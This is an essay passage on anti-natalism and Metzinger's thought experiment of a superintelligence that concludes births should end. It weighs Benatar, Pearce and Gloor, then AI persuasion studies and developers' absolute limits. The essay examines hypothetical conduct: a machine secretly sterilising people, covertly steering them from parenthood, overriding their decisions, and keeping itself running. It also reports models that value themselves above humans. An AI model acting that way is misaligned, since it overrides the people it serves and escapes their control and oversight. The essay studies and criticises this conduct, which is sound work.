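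Simon Knutsson gave a different defence in *The World Destruction Argument* (2019), arguing that Smart's objection is no reason to prefer classical utilitarianism, which faces objections at least as serious. Suppose a ruler could painlessly kill 8 billion people whose remaining lives were worth +20 each and replace them with 8 billion others with lives worth +21 each. The total would rise from 160 billion to 168 billion, so a classical utilitarian ruler would have a duty to kill everyone. That may be even harder to accept than Smart's case, where the ruler at least kills to spare people suffering.

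Knutsson's reply succeeds against critics who are classical utilitarians, but it does not make negative utilitarianism a safer goal for a machine. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed can reject both rulers on the grounds that both theories leave out that right.

A machine that would end births but not kill people must therefore care about something besides the amount of suffering. In the German version, Metzinger describes killing as a violation of the *individual rights* of beings who already exist, which suggests that the machine might care about those rights. It could have learned to respect them from the values people originally gave it. But then minimising suffering cannot override everything else, and Metzinger does not say how much suffering a right can outweigh.

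### Not starting a life and ending one

Benatar also needs to explain why people who should never have existed should be left alive. He thinks it would be better, other things being equal, for humanity to die out sooner rather than later, which seems to favour killing. But other things are not equal, because a killing-extinction, unlike a dying-extinction, cuts lives short. He thinks that even if it is bad for people to die at all, it is worse for them to die earlier than they need to.

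This depends on the idea that a life not worth starting can still be worth continuing, because a living person normally has an interest in staying alive, and death deprives her of any good things ahead. Benatar has since added that death is also bad because it annihilates the person, regardless of what else it takes from her.

Benatar gives some weight to this interest even in a guinea pig. Häyry imagined the last human being dying and leaving a healthy guinea pig called Marzipan, who would eventually be miserable without anyone to care for her. He expected Benatar to approve of killing her painlessly, as someone concerned only with minimising suffering would. Benatar said that this would be right if she were suffering unspeakably now, but harder to justify when she had a significant period of normal life ahead.

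Critics have argued that Benatar cannot separate the two judgments. *Better to Return Whence We Came* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2022) starts from Benatar's own table, on which absent pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Epicurus held that death cannot deprive anybody, because the person who dies no longer exists. If Epicurus was right, the absence of pain after death is good and the absence of pleasure is not bad, just as for someone who never exists. Benatar's asymmetry would then lead to pro-mortalism.

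Benatar replies that his view implies this only when combined with Epicurus's, which few people believe. He adds that if Epicurus were right, killing someone would not be bad for the victim, which is harder to accept than anti-natalism. He also points out that an Epicurean cannot consistently say that death is good for anyone. Sullivan-Bissett answers that unpopularity is a weak objection from someone whose own view is so unpopular. She also thinks that an Epicurean can borrow Benatar's claim that absent pain is good even if nobody enjoys its absence. This is a fair use of his table, but it shows only that Benatar needs Epicurus to be wrong, and most philosophers think Epicurus was wrong.

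In *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, Leak (2026) grants Benatar that death can deprive people of good things, but argues that it is a net loss to someone only if the rest of her life would have been good on balance. Yet Benatar describes even the best lives as very poor. He allows that a cheerful outlook can make a life better. If someone's remaining life had a value of −20 without her optimism, and her optimism added 30, the total would be +10 and her life would be worth continuing. Leak thinks that if lives are as bad as Benatar says, optimism could make few of them worth continuing.

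Leak thinks annihilation does not help Benatar much either. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagined Limbo Man, who would choose to spend part of his life in a coma so that his life would end later, even though he would gain no extra experiences. This suggests that people dread the end itself, as well as the loss of good things. Kamm also imagined offering him a few more good things if he gave up the coma. Leak thinks he should accept, so putting off annihilation cannot be worth very much. Limbo Man will be annihilated whichever he chooses, which may make the test seem unfair, but a murder victim would also have died eventually.

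The weaker step is from saying that lives are very poor to saying that people's remaining years are worse than nothing. Suppose a man had a terrible childhood illness worth −50, and the rest of his life is worth +30, nearly all of it still to come. His whole life is worth −20, so by the machine's arithmetic nobody should have started it. But the illness is over, and killing him now would take away almost all of the +30. This defence works best for people whose worst suffering is behind them, but Benatar stresses the ailments of old age. People who doubt that most lives are bad can answer more simply that, on the survey evidence, the average participant had more good experience than bad.

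Even if death would be better for someone, that doesn't give anyone else permission to kill her. A surgeon who operates on a patient after she refuses wrongs her, even if the operation does her good. The machine could therefore leave living people alone without believing that their lives are good, provided it believes that whether to go on living is their decision.

### Would the same rights protect births?

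Whether a right against killing also protects Anna's fertility depends on why killing is wrong. If it is wrong only because it takes away years of life, then secretly making her infertile is a much smaller wrong, since she will still live out her life, and the machine could argue that the suffering it spares her daughter outweighs her loss. That argument is weaker if killing is wrong because it takes a decision that belongs to somebody else. Sullivan-Bissett reports Simon Cushing's suggestion that a murderer can wrong his victim even if death does not harm her, because he destroys the basis of her right of self-determination. A right to direct one's own life would naturally cover whether to try for a child. It would rule out secretly manipulating Anna as well as secretly making her infertile.

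Earl (2021), in *Against Procreative Moral Rights*, defends narrower protection. Earl argues that people have no separate right to have children, and that interference usually wrongs them by violating other rights, such as the rights to privacy and to control of their own bodies. In his main example, Jada cannot carry a pregnancy and wants a surrogate to carry an embryo made from her egg. The law forbids this to save medical resources and help orphans find parents sooner, and a board rejects her appeal. She may still adopt, and nobody has interfered with her body or her home. Earl thinks the law may be bad policy but does not violate her rights.

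By this standard, a secret contraceptive in Anna's drinking water would violate her right to control her body. The secret housing plan would not violate that right, since it does not touch her body and leaves her free to do as she likes at home. One important difference from Jada's case is that Jada knew about the law and could appeal against it, while Anna cannot appeal against a policy whose purpose she does not know.

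Even bodily rights have limits in Earl's account. They forbid killing an innocent person to make an economy more efficient or to give millions of people hours of pleasure. But they can be overridden when that is necessary to prevent very serious harm to others, and Earl notes that few people would uphold the right not to be killed at the cost of millions of lives. A machine that regards nearly every life as a serious harm would think that nearly every birth met this condition. It would conclude that it had to override Anna's right to protect her daughter. It would not need to kill Anna, because making her infertile would achieve the same result. Rights of this kind might therefore stop the machine from killing people but not from secretly controlling births. If people found a cure for the infertility, these rights might not stop it from killing either.

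Benatar faces the same difficulty when he discusses reproductive freedom. He thinks people have a duty not to have children and therefore no moral right to have them, but he defends a *legal* right to have them, much as a legal right to free speech protects people who say stupid or wicked things. He defends this right because of what a ban would involve. The state would have to pry into people's private lives and force women to have abortions, and other women would give birth in hiding at great risk to themselves. He does not think autonomy is enough to justify the right to have children, because the law lets a serious enough harm override autonomy, and he thinks every birth is a serious harm.

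Benatar then considers a society that could avoid all this by putting a safe contraceptive in the drinking water without telling anyone. He says the case troubles his "liberal instincts", and the best defence of reproductive freedom he can find is that people may reasonably disagree about whether existence is a harm. He argues that disagreement alone is not enough, because slave owners also disagreed with abolitionists about whether slavery was harmful. He does not claim that his own critics are unreasonable, since his view has yet to face the best possible objections. But he thinks that if it survived them, the case for a legal right to have children might collapse. He takes comfort in the thought that liberal governments would withdraw the right far too late rather than too early.

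Neither safeguard would work well against Metzinger's machine. People in the story acknowledge that it is a better moral thinker than they are, so it could claim to have considered every objection and found that no reasonable disagreement remained. Unlike a government, it also could not be voted out for ending all births. The right would protect people from such a machine only if it held even when they were wrong and the machine knew it. Patients have this kind of right against their doctors, since they can turn down sound medical advice. But a patient who refuses treatment mostly risks her own health, while the machine would say that Anna's refusal harms her daughter.

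A test of likely approval would help Anna. In *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility* (2025), Andrea Sauchelli discusses Daniel Pallies's argument that it can be permissible to make someone worse off if she will probably approve. For example, a man might wake his tired wife to show her the funny position in which their baby has fallen asleep. Most people are glad they were born, so parents can usually expect their child's approval, but the machine could not expect Anna to approve of being made infertile.

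Sauchelli replies to Pallies that some evils are so grave that, once there are enough of them, no amount of good or later approval can make up for them. He concludes that people share a responsibility to stop having children and to develop "morally permissible means" of ending procreation. If the machine accepted his reply without requiring the means to be morally permissible, it could disregard Anna's disapproval just as it disregards her daughter's likely gladness. That requirement protects Anna only if whether a method is permissible does not depend on how much evil it would prevent.

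Anti-natalists who accept such a restriction must also accept that births will continue as long as people refuse to stop. Benatar wrote in the preface to his book that it would not deter people from having children.

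## Ending suffering without ending humanity

If people keep having children regardless of what Metzinger's superintelligence tells them, it could try to improve those children's lives. Metzinger calls this Scenario 2. He writes that even if nearly every life is bad now, people might be able to change that through meditation, new psychoactive drugs or neurotechnology, and that the superintelligence might help them redesign their own brains.

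He describes two possible results. People might still feel pleasure and pain but have more good in their lives than bad, or they might leave the difference between pleasure and pain behind and live in a "selfless form of choiceless awareness". In the first case, a woman would still enjoy her breakfast and mind when her train is late, whereas in the second she would notice the delay but no longer experience it as happening to her.

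Metzinger's essay gives no mechanism for either scenario, but his four conditions for suffering suggest one for the second. *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) points out that blocking any one of these conditions would prevent suffering. One condition is having a self-model, and Metzinger thinks there is good evidence for a minimal kind of experience without any sense of self. Whether anyone could live like that permanently while holding a job and raising a child is a separate question, and Metzinger claims only that his second scenario is conceivable.

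### Pearce's programme

The British philosopher David Pearce has a much more detailed plan. Like the machine, he is a negative utilitarian, but since 1995 he has argued that biotechnology should abolish suffering in all sentient life. HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project*, the text of talks he gave in 2007, explains why he thinks social reform and economic growth are not enough. Twin studies suggest that people have a partly inherited set-point of happiness, to which they tend to return after good or bad luck, so making them lastingly happier requires moving the set-point. Pearce compares three ways to abolish suffering.

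| Method | How it would work | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes ("wireheading") | They stimulate the brain's reward centres, and the pleasure does not fade with use | People in uniform bliss stop responding to the world and do not want to raise children |
| Designer drugs | They lift a person's mood for life without a crash | Every child would need medication from birth |
| Genetic engineering | It raises the inherited set-point | It is a gigantic experiment, though Pearce says the same of all sexual reproduction |

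If everyone chose electrodes, people would be very happy, but humanity would die out. Pearce therefore prefers genetic engineering, which would let moods rise and fall within a much higher range. In *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, an interview with Raal (2025), he supposes that human feelings now run from −10 to +10 and imagines a range from +70 to +100. A woman who broke her leg might drop from +95 to +72, which would prompt her to see a doctor without making her suffer. She could still prefer Mozart to Beethoven. Pearce takes as his model people with "hyperthymia", who are nearly always very happy but remain energetic and respond sensibly to what happens around them.

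Pearce argues that a brain needs differences in feeling to guide it, but that none of those feelings has to be unpleasant. This is plausible for choosing between composers, but less obviously so for pulling a hand off a hot stove. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves without noticing. Pearce can reply that they get no signal at all, whereas his redesigned people would get a milder one, but he needs evidence that a milder signal works in an emergency. In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2024), he takes hope from Jo Cameron, a woman whose unusual genes seem to spare her most physical and mental pain while leaving her otherwise normal. Her case is encouraging, but it is limited evidence of how eight billion people would fare.

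Progress has been uneven. Pearce told Raal that all existing pleasure drugs have severe drawbacks and that current antidepressants fail about half of people with depression. He was delighted in 2018 by the birth of the first babies with edited genes, but China then froze the work. In a blog post, *The Abolitionist Project*, Pearce (2009) recalls predicting that the world's last unpleasant experience will be "a precisely dateable event". He now says he is very unclear about the date. He thinks a hundred-year plan is possible in principle but doubts that any society would carry it out.

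### Gloor's three criteria

Gloor proposes three tests for a vision of the future that takes suffering seriously:

- It is cooperative and has the broadest possible support.
- It contains comparatively little suffering.
- Plans for carrying it out include safeguards against catastrophic failure.

Gloor thinks the demand for cooperation "most probably rules out universal anti-natalism". He wants a compromise that gives everyone something close to their ideal outcome. A future of happy people with little suffering could do that both for someone who wants grandchildren and for someone who cares mainly about suffering, whereas universal childlessness gives the first person nothing. He thinks the second scenario could meet this standard if people with very different outlooks could all regard its details as mostly utopian.

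Gloor asks for "comparatively little" suffering because he thinks insisting on none would be uncooperative. Some people's idea of a good life includes rock climbing, with its aching muscles and moments of fear. He compares someone who complains about small traces of suffering in utopia to a spoiled child who dislikes the colour of a new car the day after surviving a crash in the old one.

His argument against universal anti-natalism is political and does not show that the machine is wrong. A compromise also includes only those who can bargain. It leaves out the children whom the machine wants to spare from suffering, just as an agreement between two farmers on where to build a pigsty leaves out the pigs.

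The demand for safeguards might even favour extinction. Suppose the second scenario has a 99 per cent chance of producing a wonderful world and a 1 per cent chance of producing one with a thousand times as much suffering as ours. Someone who cares mainly about suffering might prefer a planet with no people left to suffer. Gloor accepts that utopias may be fragile, and thinks people with his priorities may gain most by preventing the worst outcomes. But an attempt to end all births could also fail badly, for example by starting the war that Metzinger predicts.

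### Does a better life answer the machine?

A machine that gives suffering extra weight has to change its verdict once suffering nearly disappears. If suffering has a weight of 2, a life with 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering is worth −20. If the machine cut the suffering to 4 units, the same life would be worth +52, and it would be bad only if the weight exceeded 15. In Metzinger's story, the machine decides to minimise suffering "given its current environment", so it might decide differently if that environment changed.

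Yet Metzinger also imagines the machine telling people that only the anti-natalist scenario is plausible and justifiable. It points out that beings like us can never be truly rational or compassionate towards themselves, because evolution has optimised us not to notice our own faults. This is a good reason to doubt that people could redesign themselves wisely, but it gives the machine little reason not to do it for them, since the redesigned people would no longer have that limitation.

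The machine could make a better argument based on delay. If it took twenty years to perfect the new kind of mind, 2.6 billion more people would be born with the old kind in that time, at 130 million births a year. But this only supports waiting twenty years, and women who wanted children could freeze their eggs in the meantime. A machine that gave this advice would be what Häyry and Sukenick call a selective pronatalist, not an anti-natalist.

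Improving people's lives would not answer Benatar's argument, because he holds that any harm at all makes existence worse than never existing. Pearce's redesigned people would never feel worse than +70, but Benatar counts frustrated wishes and death as harms too. By his reasoning, a woman who lives happily for 200 years but dies without finishing her novel would have been better off never existing. Even if the machine abolished disappointment and death as well as pain, existence would only be as good as non-existence, because Benatar thinks that pleasures nobody would have missed give existence no advantage.

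Gould (2021), in *Future minds and a new challenge to anti-natalism*, argues that Benatar's asymmetry concerns minds like ours, and that technology might one day produce minds for whom coming into existence is no harm. Gould concludes that humanity should not go extinct "quite yet", at least until the next stages of intelligent life have emerged. Lougheed (2023), in *Future minds are not a challenge to anti-natalism*, replies that this misunderstands Benatar, whose argument does not weigh harms against benefits. On Benatar's argument, if a child born today will suffer any harm, creating her is unjustified, whatever her generation might later achieve.

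Lougheed is right about Benatar, but Gould's argument is stronger if the machine can add up the value of different lives. Suppose three more generations, 24 billion people in all, had lives worth −20 each, and their work led to 100 billion new minds with lives worth +50 each. The total would be +4,520 billion. An anti-natalist could object that the 24 billion would suffer for the benefit of others. Lougheed considers two readings of Gould that allow weighing harms against benefits, and thinks they also fail.

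Gould's case for keeping humanity going is also weaker if a superintelligence already exists, because it might be able to create the new minds without another human generation. But Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, uses an anti-natalist argument to conclude that we should not create AI beings whose interests would exceed ours, because they would endanger both their own survival and humanity's.

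Pearce avoids the dispute by starting from what people will do. He calls himself a "soft" anti-natalist and thinks nobody is entitled to bring more involuntary suffering into the world. He told Raal he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering. But people who accept anti-natalism have no children, so he expects future generations to come from those who reject it. If people will keep having children anyway, even someone who agrees with Benatar has a reason to want those children to suffer less.

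### Would people fight this too?

Metzinger thinks humanity would "probably also" declare war over the second scenario. This is surprising, since that scenario would not end anyone's life or prevent any births. His explanation of existence bias suggests why. He thinks the brain identifies with its model of itself and forces us to protect that model. A machine that offered selfless awareness would be offering to dissolve that model, and many people might see little difference between that and death. The explanation fits Pearce's plan less well, because his plan leaves the self and most of its preferences in place.

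On HedWeb, Pearce explains why he expects people to accept the change. Parents will soon be able to choose some of their children's genes, and he thinks most will choose genes for happiness because happy children are more fun to raise. He admits that this argument is not decisive, partly because people who no longer aged would fill the planet, and societies might then control who has children. He also points out that scattered religious opposition to anaesthesia lasted little more than 15 years.

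To expose our bias towards the status quo, Pearce imagines that we meet aliens who have abolished suffering, and asks whether we would urge them to bring it back. Hardly anyone would, but a widower who would not wish grief on the aliens might still refuse a pill that stopped him from grieving for his wife. Pearce has some sympathy with this refusal. He would want his own death to make his friends less happy, though he doubts he is entitled to want them to suffer.

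Whether rewriting minds takes less from people than ending births depends on whether they have a choice. If the machine offers to edit the genes of Anna, the 30-year-old who would like a daughter, or those of her embryo, she can accept and still have the child she wants. If it asks her to remain childless, she has to give up that child to agree. When people are free to refuse, rewriting minds clearly takes less from them than ending births.

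Rewriting Anna's mind against her will might take more from her than secretly making her infertile. Infertility would leave her judgment intact, so she could object if she found out. After a rewrite, she might thank the machine, but her thanks would be no evidence that she had benefited, since the machine would have produced them. The machine could also remove her wish for a daughter, which would end births without any argument.

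Editing an embryo avoids this problem because there is nobody yet to overrule. No child consents to her genes, whether or not they are edited. The greater danger is that one designer might repeat the same mistake in everyone, whereas in ordinary reproduction one child's bad luck does not affect the whole species.

### The animals left behind

Neither version of the second scenario automatically helps starving wild animals. Human extinction would not help them either, and might lead to more of them starving. Vinding (2021), in *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, points out that Benatar counts the animals that suffer when people destroy their habitats, but not the animals that would otherwise have been born there. Replacing a wood with a car park may prevent the birth of thousands of mice and frogs a year, most of which would have died young. An essay for anti-natalists on the website Reducing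 Suffering concludes that voluntary human extinction would probably increase the total violence and starvation that wild animals endure.

That conclusion is uncertain, because farm animals would disappear if people did. HedWeb calls animal agriculture the world's worst source of severe and readily avoidable suffering. Whether human extinction would help animals overall depends on how much suffering farms cause, how many wild animals would replace people, and which of them can feel. Vinding says his analysis is incomplete. He claims only that persuading people to remain childless is unlikely to be the best way to reduce suffering, and thinks it would be quite a coincidence if it were.

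Vinding (2015), in *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering*, argues that negative utilitarians should not aim for human extinction, because it would remove the only known creatures that might one day help wild animals on purpose. He argues that humanity must engage with the world to minimise suffering. He later suggested that anti-natalists should focus on the case for preventing births among wild animals, which he thinks is easier to make.

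Pearce would redesign whole ecosystems and control wild populations with contraception. He also hopes to use gene drives, which pass an edited gene to far more than the usual half of an animal's offspring. He thinks a few hundred edited animals could spread a low-pain version of the gene SCN9A through an entire species, even if that version slightly reduced each animal's chances of survival. The animals would still need monitoring, because feeling less pain would not stop them from starving. Metzinger doubts that even a superintelligence could free wild animals from suffering.

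### Machines that suffer

Human extinction might also leave conscious machines behind. Metzinger fears that they could repeat evolution's explosion of suffering. In 2021 he called for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Governments could lift the ban early or extend it as research progressed. He argues that nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons, and that we do not understand consciousness well enough to calculate this risk.

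There might be no conscious machines for centuries, or there might be far more of them than human beings. A machine's intelligence is no guide to its suffering, since a fairly stupid one could be in agony. Metzinger also warns that a company might find its system learns faster if it has a painful motive that the system cannot switch off. The research needed to prevent artificial suffering might itself produce the first case of it.

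*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's case for the ban in *Artificial Suffering* rests on a category error. Pearce doubts that digital computers can have unified experiences. He thinks the parts of a computer never combine into a single mind, just as about 330 million conscious Americans exchange information without forming one. But he concedes that being wrong would profoundly affect his programme, and Metzinger's argument requires only that Pearce might be wrong.

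An argument against creating conscious machines because they might suffer is hard to limit to machines, since every human birth also risks more suffering. Chomanski (2021), in *Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, examines three arguments against creating AI that might be conscious and finds that each, if applied consistently, makes human procreation morally problematic at best. Metzinger could answer that parents know roughly what a human life is like, and that children cannot rapidly make huge numbers of copies of themselves. These differences make the ban on conscious machines more urgent, but they do not show that having children is acceptable.

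The ban would also make the second scenario harder to achieve. To find a brain that never suffers, a superintelligence might simulate millions of brains and discard those that suffer. If the simulations were conscious, this search could cause the explosion of suffering that Metzinger wants to prevent.

### Would a compassionate machine stay?

Metzinger's superintelligence would not cling to its own existence, but after the last human died, it would still have wild animals and perhaps conscious machines to help. Even if it sterilised every animal that could feel, simpler creatures might later evolve the ability to feel. Eduard von Hartmann had a similar fear that another species like ours would appear. A consistent machine would therefore keep itself running, unless it expected to cause more suffering than it prevented.

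It is less clear that the machine would want humans to stay. Vinding's argument makes sense for human anti-natalists, who cannot count on a superintelligence to look after the animals. But a machine that could persuade eight billion people to have no children, and then care for the last of them, could probably release gene-edited mice without human help. If looking after the animals is too hard for a superintelligence, it is probably too hard for people too.

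People might still be useful if the machine broke down or began to make serious mistakes, because somebody would need to repair it or switch it off. Keeping 10,000 caretakers might add very little suffering compared with what they could prevent. An anti-natalist could extend Benatar's case for phased extinction to justify births that protected billions of animals. The machine could also redesign the caretakers so that they suffered very little.

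But if it could do that for 10,000 people, it could presumably do it for everyone who wanted children. A less capable machine might be able to sterilise animals and humans but not improve their lives. A machine that could rebuild mice so that they hardly suffered would need a separate reason to let them live on while humanity died out.

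## Present AI systems and the rules written for them

No existing AI system could redesign a mouse's mind, and none has measured the world's suffering as the machine in Metzinger's thought experiment has. But hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and some presumably ask whether life is worth living. The large language models behind these chatbots learn to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then train them further to be helpful and harmless.

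### Asking models whether life is worth living

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models from six developers a survey adapted from human psychology. One question was whether human life is "on balance something to be affirmed and celebrated, or endured and accepted". All eight chose the first answer in all ten runs.

As a group, the same models rated the world as less good and less safe than people did when responding to statements such as "Most things in the world are good". On a scale from 0 to 5, a sample of 5,171 people averaged 3.35 for the belief that the world is good and 2.88 for the belief that it is safe. Claude Opus 5 came close to the human average. These ratings are compatible with the earlier result, since someone can think the world is dangerous and still celebrate every birth.

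Neither questionnaire tests anti-natalism. The question about life's worth offered only one alternative to celebrating life, the view that life holds more suffering and limitation and can at best be endured. The survey had no option for Benatar's view that a life can be worth continuing but not worth starting.

Opper's informal online poll *人類は生まれるべきではなかった。是か非か* (roughly, "Humanity should not have been born: right or wrong?") put the more direct question in its title to a panel of 50 models. All 47 votes were "No". Some models appear more than once, so the poll covers fewer than 47 different systems. One model, Codestral, voted "No" but then argued that it is more humane to consider alternatives to creating sentient beings.

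Most of the other models' answers mentioned art, science or love. Several also included the argument that the question is self-defeating because only beings who exist can ask it. This argument is poor, since the survivors of a shipwreck may well be right that the ship should never have sailed, even though only they can say so.

The poll also asked about the past, and someone who thinks humanity's appearance was a misfortune might still want people today to have grandchildren. No published study appears to have asked a range of models, under controlled conditions, whether births should end.

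### How much the wording matters

Studies of other moral questions show that results from a single prompt can be misleading. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o to the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley kills one person but saves several. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with four current OpenAI models and varied the wording. GPT-4o had looked less utilitarian because questions beginning "Should I...?" led it to refuse to give advice. When Himmelreich asked "Is it morally permissible...?", all four models tended to give utilitarian answers.

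A researcher who asked only the first question would have mistaken caution about giving advice for a moral principle. The answers to "Should I have a child?" and "Is it permissible to have a child?" might differ in a similar way.

Some answers are more stable. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues reworded all 18 of their statements about the world, the models' scores changed by an average of 0.15 points, though that test did not cover the question about life's worth. Changing the context had larger effects. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care shifted more than half of the models' positions on the wider survey and made them rate the world as safer. Their ratings of the world also rose after two copies of the same model talked freely for 60 messages.

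*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found more order in models' preferences. Independently sampled choices from a model were highly coherent, and more so in larger models. If a model with coherent preferences chooses A over B and B over C, it also chooses A over C. In some cases, the models' choices placed a higher value on the models themselves than on humans. Coherence suggests that the choices are not random, but it does not make them right, because prejudiced preferences can also be coherent.

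### Why a unanimous vote proves little

The 47 votes against anti-natalism were not independent. Lopez-Sola and colleagues point out that the models in their sample share training data and were trained with similar methods. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than 47 independent votes would be.

Human writing comes from people who are mostly glad to be alive. If Metzinger is right about existence bias, a model that learned from their writing would pick up the bias and affirm life even if nearly every life were bad. The model would also affirm life if he is wrong and those people judged their lives accurately. The poll would come out the same either way, so someone who gave anti-natalism a 5 per cent chance of being true before seeing it should still give it about 5 per cent afterwards.

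Later training also changes the answers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, from before and after its developer, Meta, trained it to be helpful and harmless. The earlier version's ratings of how good and safe the world is fell within the human range, while the later version rated the world as significantly less good and less safe. They suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in people's requests may come to represent the world as more dangerous. One pair of models cannot establish that explanation, but the two versions differed only in their training.

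*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that models, much like people, treat pulling a lever to divert a trolley differently from pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. People may feel a physical aversion to pushing, but a model has no body. It probably learned the distinction from how people describe such cases, and safety training may have reinforced it. A model may have learned in the same way to write that love makes life worthwhile.

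A vote for anti-natalism would be equally weak evidence, since a developer could presumably get one by training a model on Mainländer and Zapffe. A model's argument is more useful than its vote because a reader can check an argument without trusting its source.

### How well machines persuade

Language models are already good at changing people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers compared the results with those of a neutral chat on another topic.

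| Persuader | Extra agreement compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, they practised against it as coaching and saw what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them.

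The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. The first finding is a correlation, but it suggests that a machine does not have to be superintelligent to persuade people as easily with bad reasons as with good ones.

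In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

None of this shows that a machine could talk someone out of wanting children. The participants risked at most a pound, and probably few of them had based their plans for the next twenty years on a policy proposal. Anna's wish for a daughter may depend on her own childhood, her partner and how she imagines growing old, and 37 facts about suffering might not affect any of that. The persuaders in the study were also strangers, so the results do not show whether an AI would influence Anna more than her mother does.

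The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Anna is 30 and may have more than ten years to change her mind back.

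But Anna might also talk to a machine every day, and the researchers did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Among participants who opposed a proposal at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of humans. People who are undecided about having children might be easier to influence than Anna, and a machine could lower the birth rate by persuading only some of them.

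### What developers have written

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Most of it relies on Claude's judgment, but it also contains a short list of absolute limits. One forbids Claude to take part in any attempt to kill or disempower most or all of humanity. Anthropic wants Claude to keep to these limits even when it meets a seemingly compelling argument for crossing one, including an argument it thought of itself. Claude may grant that the argument is interesting and plausible and still refuse to act on it.

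The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out rules for its models, rules out helping with genocide, crimes against humanity or weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI also commits not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people on a large scale or undermine human autonomy. A model must not adopt goals of its own, such as enforcing morality, or let a user's moral or logical arguments change how it interprets its highest rules.

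Neither list of absolute limits mentions births. The table gives a plausible reading of how the two documents would apply to different ways of ending births.

| Method | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Giving honest arguments to someone who asks | Allowed | Allowed |
| Secretly steering people away from parenthood | Forbidden as manipulation, but perhaps not by an absolute limit | Forbidden, and on a large scale contrary to an absolute limit |
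| Secretly making everyone infertile | Probably forbidden absolutely, as disempowering humanity | Forbidden absolutely, probably as a crime against humanity |
| Killing everyone | Forbidden absolutely | Forbidden absolutely |

Secretly making people infertile is the hardest case for Anthropic's wording. It would kill nobody, and people would keep their governments, money and armies. But they would lose control over whether humanity continues, which is arguably the greatest power they have. Anthropic intends its absolute limits for flagrant cases and leaves the rest to Claude's judgment, so a machine that believed it was helping people might not recognise this as a flagrant case. The treaty that founded the International Criminal Court is more explicit, listing enforced sterilisation as a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

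Anthropic wants Claude to be free to reach controversial conclusions when thinking about ethics, and hopes that if Claude comes to see further than people do, it will use legitimate argument to help them see further too. Metzinger's machine would be doing roughly this by gently presenting its research. But Anthropic also wants Claude to treat a serious conflict with widely shared values as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. On Gloor's question about a veto, Anthropic vetoes certain actions but not the conclusion. OpenAI's rules would stop Metzinger's machine when it "decides to act benevolently", because it would then be pursuing a goal nobody had given it.

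The rules on manipulation are harder to apply. Anthropic tells Claude to influence people only through legitimate means such as evidence, sound arguments and relevant appeals to emotion, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses. A machine that gave Anna 37 accurate facts in 14 minutes would engage her judgment little more than a liar would if she had no time to examine them and 37 false claims would have worked just as well. It might still seem to comply, because the facts were accurate.

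Written rules do not guarantee good behaviour either. Lopez-Sola and colleagues sent their eight models 300 harmful requests about subjects such as biology and chemistry. The two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always responded safely, while the other five did so 36 to 72 per cent of the time.

### The case for absolute limits

Barrington argues in *Absolutist AI* (2023) for training AI systems never to do certain things, however much good they expect to result. If an AI wants to kill millions of innocent people, it is far more likely to be misaligned than to be right about what we want, so we should expect a ban on such killing to improve its behaviour.

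For example, suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that we would want the killing, in which case the AI would want it too. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI would want it by mistake. If the AI does want to kill, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that it has made a mistake.

The argument is less decisive for a peaceful end to births. Someone might think there is a 1 per cent chance that people would want this on reflection, and still put the chance of a mistake at one in a thousand. They should then conclude that a machine recommending it is ten times as likely to be right as mistaken. But Barrington calls an AI aligned when it behaves how we want it to. Hardly anyone currently wants humanity to die out, so if present wishes are the standard, the case for a ban is almost as strong as the case against mass killing.

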